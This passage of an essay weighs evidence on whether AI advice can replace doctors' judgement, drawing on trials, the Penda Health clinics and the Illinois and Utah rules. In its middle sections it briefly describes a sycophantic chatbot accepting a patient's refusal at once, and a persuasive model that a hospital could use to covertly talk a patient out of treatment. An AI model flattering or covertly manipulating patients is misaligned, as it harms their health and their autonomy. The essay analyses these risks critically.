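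The trials also provide the least evidence about the people in greatest danger. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone with a significant risk of suicide or severe depression, and Huang and colleagues excluded people with a recent suicide attempt or a diagnosed mental illness. These precautions were sensible, but a public chatbot doesn't screen its users this way. Someone whom a trial would have referred to a clinician can use one at any hour, without staff monitoring the conversation.

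## Whether AI advice can replace human judgement in high-stakes care

Suppose an 80-year-old woman has bowel cancer that has spread to her liver. After three months of chemotherapy, a scan shows that the tumours have stopped growing. Each infusion leaves her exhausted for a week, and her fingertips have gone numb, which bothers her because she plays the piano. Her daughter wants her to carry on. She may lose months of life if she stops too soon, or spend her remaining time in bed if she continues too long.

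An oncologist has to estimate how long a patient is likely to live with and without more treatment, explain this to her, learn what she fears and values, recommend something, and answer for the recommendation. He may do all five in one appointment, but they require different abilities, so a language model could be better than him at one and useless at another.

### What doing each task well would mean

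Estimating her prognosis is the closest of the five to calculation. A model might give her a 40% chance of living another year with treatment and a 25% chance without it. Researchers can check such figures by following patients. About 40% of those given a 40% chance should survive the year, and this should also hold among people in their eighties, who seldom take part in cancer trials. The estimates should also differ between patients, because a model that gave everyone the average would be accurate overall but wouldn't help her.

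To explain the estimate, a model could give the percentages as numbers of people. Of 100 women like her, about 25 would live another year without treatment, 15 more would do so because of it, and 60 would die within the year either way. The model could repeat this in simpler words as often as she asked. The explanation is good if she can then say roughly what the treatment offers her, whatever an expert thinks of the wording.

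It is harder to check whether someone has learned what the patient values. A model can ask her, and the AMIE studies suggest it can take a competent medical history by text. But she says she wants to keep fighting when her daughter is in the room, and she might say something else alone. Whoever asks has done it well if she recognises the account of her wishes as her own, and still does a week later.

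A recommendation has to combine a patient's prognosis with her wishes, and software can get this wrong even when all its facts are right. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, describe how critics accused IBM's Watson for Oncology of "machine paternalism" because it ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and not by quality of life. Such a ranking would decide which of these mattered more before the patient had said what she wanted. There is no correct answer to check her decision against, but researchers could still test a model on it. The recommendation should be able to change when they change what she cares about, but not when they change only the order in which she lists her symptoms.

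Even a model as skilled as an oncologist could not answer for its recommendation as he can. Suppose a patient continues treatment on her oncologist's advice and spends her last good month in hospital with an infection. Her daughter can ask him why he advised it. He can explain what he knew at the time, admit what he overlooked, face a complaint, and advise his next patient differently. If a model had given the advice, it could generate reasons on request, but the daughter would have no such person to question.

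### The case for keeping a doctor in charge

Kathryn Montgomery, a scholar of literature and medicine, argued in *How Doctors Think* (2006) that medicine is a practice that uses science, rather than a science itself. Doctors need what Aristotle called *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to work out what to do in a particular case when general rules don't settle it. Montgomery noted that doctors' maxims often contradict each other. Doctors learn to look for one diagnosis that explains everything, but also to expect that an old patient may well have several diseases. Experience teaches them which maxim fits a given patient. The woman's oncologist might know that stable tumours are a reason to continue treatment, and also that it is a reason to stop when a patient no longer goes out.

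This account of practical wisdom describes good doctors well, but it does not show that only a person can do what they do. Language models also learn from many cases and do not simply apply written rules. If practical wisdom leads to better decisions, the benefit should be measurable when doctors and models advise the same patients. Some doctors also have much less practical wisdom than others, and a patient can't easily tell how much her own doctor has.

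The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe gives a stronger reason in *What is Clinical Medicine?*, published on the Blog of the APA. Patients do not always have fixed values that an adviser can look up, and they can make choices that work against the values they have. His example is Diane, who refused treatment for leukaemia although it offered her a 25% chance of survival. Her physician, Timothy Quill, had known her for years and had seen her overcome alcoholism and depression, so he expected her to change her mind. Over several meetings, he came to think that refusing was right for her.

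A patient could also talk with a chatbot several times, but a sycophantic chatbot would have accepted Diane's refusal in the first conversation. Quill's agreement mattered to her partly because he had disagreed at first. This objection applies to many systems, though not to every possible one.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *The Warmth of Medicine*, point to further signs that patients don't put into words, such as a trembling voice, cold hands, or a lump that a doctor can feel. The woman may glance at her daughter before she answers. Yang and Liu also argue that doctors take moral responsibility and act with courage when the evidence runs out, and they want trainees to have "AI-free clinical time" to learn to think for themselves. They call doctors irreplaceable but concede that nobody has properly tested AI in long relationships or at the bedside. This lack of testing is a reason to be cautious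 about replacing doctors, but it doesn't prove that AI can't replace them.

The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, who cared for his wife through a decade of Alzheimer's disease, thinks of care as staying with someone through an illness. In Harvard Magazine's *How to Care for Patients in AI-Driven Medicine*, he says that AI cannot replace human caregivers but could provide the detailed follow-up that patients often don't get. For example, a system could contact a cancer patient five days after each infusion to ask about fever. This would not take anything away from an oncologist who would not have made that call.

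### Four kinds of doctor

Part of the disagreement is about what a doctor should do in this conversation. In 1992, Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship. The table applies them to the woman's case.

| Model | What the doctor does | What she might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Decides what is best for her and steers her towards it | "It's time to stop. You need to get your strength back." |
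| Informative | Supplies the facts and leaves the choice to her | "About 40 in 100 live a year with treatment, and 25 without. Which would you prefer?" |
| Interpretive | Helps her work out what she wants | "You've mentioned the piano three times. Is that what you'd miss most?" |
| Deliberative | Discusses which values are worth pursuing, and may try to persuade her | "I think you're doing this for your daughter, and I don't think you should." |

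Zohny and colleagues argue that language models can imitate all four of the Emanuels' consultation styles, so patients could choose the one they want. Few doctors have the time or skill to switch between styles. The researchers gave GPT-4 the Emanuels' own example, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer, and asked it to write a dialogue in each style, and the styles are recognisable in the results. The paternalistic doctor urges prompt surgery, the informative one lists options, and the interpretive one asks about her work and children.

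But GPT-4 wrote both the patient's lines and the doctor's, and like other simulated patients, this one answers clearly as soon as the doctor asks. The deliberative doctor is also a weak imitation, at least in the published excerpts. A deliberative doctor differs from an interpretive one by arguing that some values are better than others, but this one only keeps asking the patient which values matter most to her. Zohny and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one case and no real patients.

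The dialogues also differ in their medical advice. For the same tumour, the paternalistic doctor recommends removing the breast, while the deliberative one arranges to remove only the tumour. A patient who picks a style from a menu may therefore also be choosing an operation without knowing it.

Zohny and colleagues worry that patients will choose a style that confirms what they already think. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was better than human debaters at changing people's minds, especially when it had personal information about them. A model that has just learned what the 80-year-old woman fears would have that kind of information. A hospital that wanted to spend less on chemotherapy could use such a model to talk her out of the treatment, and she would have no way of noticing.

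### Trials of doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Supporters of replacing human judgement with AI advice mainly cite AI's accuracy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

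The trial took place in late 2023, but later trials have not settled the question it raised of what the doctor adds if the model does better alone. In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment in five simulated cases. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor's. Both arrangements improved diagnosis, but neither was clearly better than AI alone.

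*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) used questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. It randomly varied whether 101 physicians worked with GPT-5.4, with any resource they liked, or without AI. Physicians wrote better plans with AI but still scored below the leading models. They sent GPT-5.4 fewer than two messages per case on average and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's, so the physicians must have known things that the model missed.

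The scoring probably makes the models look better than they are. Wu and colleagues had eight language models propose possible actions, which specialists then rated. An automated grader counted an action as missing if the writer had not stated it. A doctor may not bother to write "come back if it gets worse", while a model almost always will. The specialists also rated only medical harm, so if the woman's case were in the test, a plan could earn full marks without mentioning the piano.

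Access to care is a better argument for replacement than a few points on such a test. Wu and colleagues judged that following the models' advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, while doing nothing could cause it in 37%. A patient who would wait months for a specialist may be safer with the model, even though its advice is sometimes dangerous. But the woman already has an oncologist, so the model should be compared with him.

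All the models did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that should have made no difference to the advice. They were less consistent than people expect a machine to be, given that it does not get tired or dislike a patient.

### Over-reliance and wrongful overriding

A doctor who works with AI can follow its advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (wrongful overriding). Over-reliance is often due to automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis, mostly of older software, in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

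In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw an answer to each question from an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

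The sources made the doctors trust CORA more, whether or not it was right. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had first been right, doctors gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 if they did not. A careful doctor should check the source, so this result weakens the case that citations will make AI advice safe.

The study's counts also show what the doctors added to CORA. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, which is better than the doctors managed with its help. They rescued 31 of its 92 wrong answers, but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the cases where it was right. In general, a doctor's review improves on the AI's answers only if

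e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. Here e was 0.125, c was 31/92 ≈ 0.34 and s was 67/644 ≈ 0.10, so the two sides were about 0.04 and 0.09, and review made the answers worse. With the same c and s, it would help only if the AI were wrong more than

s / (s + c) ≈ 24%

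of the time. So as AI improves, a doctor who reviews it no better than these doctors did will do more harm than good. Doctors who always recognised which of the two answers was right would have scored 94%, which is the best argument for teaching them to review well instead of removing them.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a doctor who prevents one death may be worth having even if he makes several minor answers wrong. The formula also needs an error rate, e. This can be measured on exam questions because they have right answers, but no one can count how often a model is wrong about a question like whether the woman should stop chemotherapy.

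In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing AI advice, leaving more than half uncorrected. They also occasionally gave up right diagnoses.

### The Penda Health clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice in the care of real patients rather than on written cases. Most of the care is provided by clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. As they type their notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers may ignore a yellow alert but must open a red one before they continue.

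The first results were encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI, though better notes do not always mean better care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

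*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the 23% as a decrease in failures, though the difference could be due to chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

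The trial provides the clearest evidence of wrongful overriding. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5%, and the experts thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the alerts were unjustified. Even if every alert that an officer followed in full was among the unjustified decisions, and so was every alert that was not clearly safe, that leaves

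716 − 195 − 82 = 439

cases in which an officer wrongly rejected some or all of a good piece of advice. The officers may have had reasons that the experts could not see in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Still, they ignored so much good advice that the trial says little about what would happen if they had followed it.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a defect that she would otherwise have missed. The alert was useful because she was there to examine him. The tool costs four cents a patient, so it does not have to help often to be worth having, but this case supports using it to supplement a clinician's judgement rather than replace it.

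### What "a human in the loop" requires

Hospitals and developers often reassure patients that there is "a human in the loop" who checks the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, argue that this oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have the time, competence, authority and relevant information. Otherwise, a reviewer's signature "can simply relocate automation bias".

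Suppose the hospital's software recommends that the woman continue chemotherapy, and her oncologist has to approve this. He needs to know what the recommendation is based on, including whether the software was trained on data from patients her age and whether it took her numb fingers into account. He also needs to know her well enough to notice if it hasn't considered her piano playing.

Clinicians also need time to check AI recommendations. A clinician with 30 to approve in a day will spend two and a half hours if he gives each one five minutes, but only ten minutes if he gives each one 20 seconds. The hospital will record 30 approvals either way. Wu and colleagues think checking every case will become impractical as AI produces more recommendations, and they expect clinicians to move towards auditing systems instead. An audit can show that a system gives bad advice to people over 75, but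 probably only after some of them have followed it.

Finally, the oncologist has to be able to change the decision. Penda's developers first planned to run the AI check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back, so they moved the check earlier. A hospital can also make it harder to change a decision by showing the woman a recommendation before her oncologist has seen it, or by requiring him to justify every disagreement in writing while letting him agree with one click.

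Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to take responsibility for every output, although models can't reliably flag uncertain outputs. The doctor is then to blame for mistakes he could not realistically have caught, while the people who chose the software and set his schedule are not. It would be fairer for the hospital and the developer to answer for the parts of the decision they control.

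### Rules in Illinois and Utah

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and, with some conditions, for tasks such as preparing notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically, or produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act protects people from unsupervised chatbots presented as therapists, but it largely doesn't cover people who confide in general chatbots, and it does nothing to help those who can't find a therapist.

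Utah is testing prescription renewals with less human involvement. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that the state had approved a 12-month pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the software can issue a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The pilot covers 192 medicines (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived these requirements and that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

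In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said nobody had consulted it beforehand and warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist, unlike the software, can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

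The 80-year-old woman, for example, may have taken lisinopril for years, but she has lost weight during chemotherapy, and her old dose might now make her faint when she stands up. A doctor who used the renewal to ask how she was would catch the problem, but one who treated it as paperwork and approved it without looking would be no better than the software. Doctronic reports that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, but this doesn't establish which kind of physician it matches.

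In April, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) told the board that the pilot was in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The office refused to suspend the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and in May its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records for renewals. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described the system as renewing prescriptions without a doctor, which does not match the office's description. The pilot has three phases, and automating renewals is meant to reduce the number of physicians needed for them.

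Utah's agreement with Doctronic runs for 12 months from signing, so the original term is due to end around the turn of the year (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). It requires Doctronic to report on physicians' reviews, patients' satisfaction and how quickly patients get their medicines. Patients will probably be satisfied with fast renewals, but to find out whether the renewals are safe, the state would also have to check how many patients kept taking a medicine that a doctor would have stopped after examining them.
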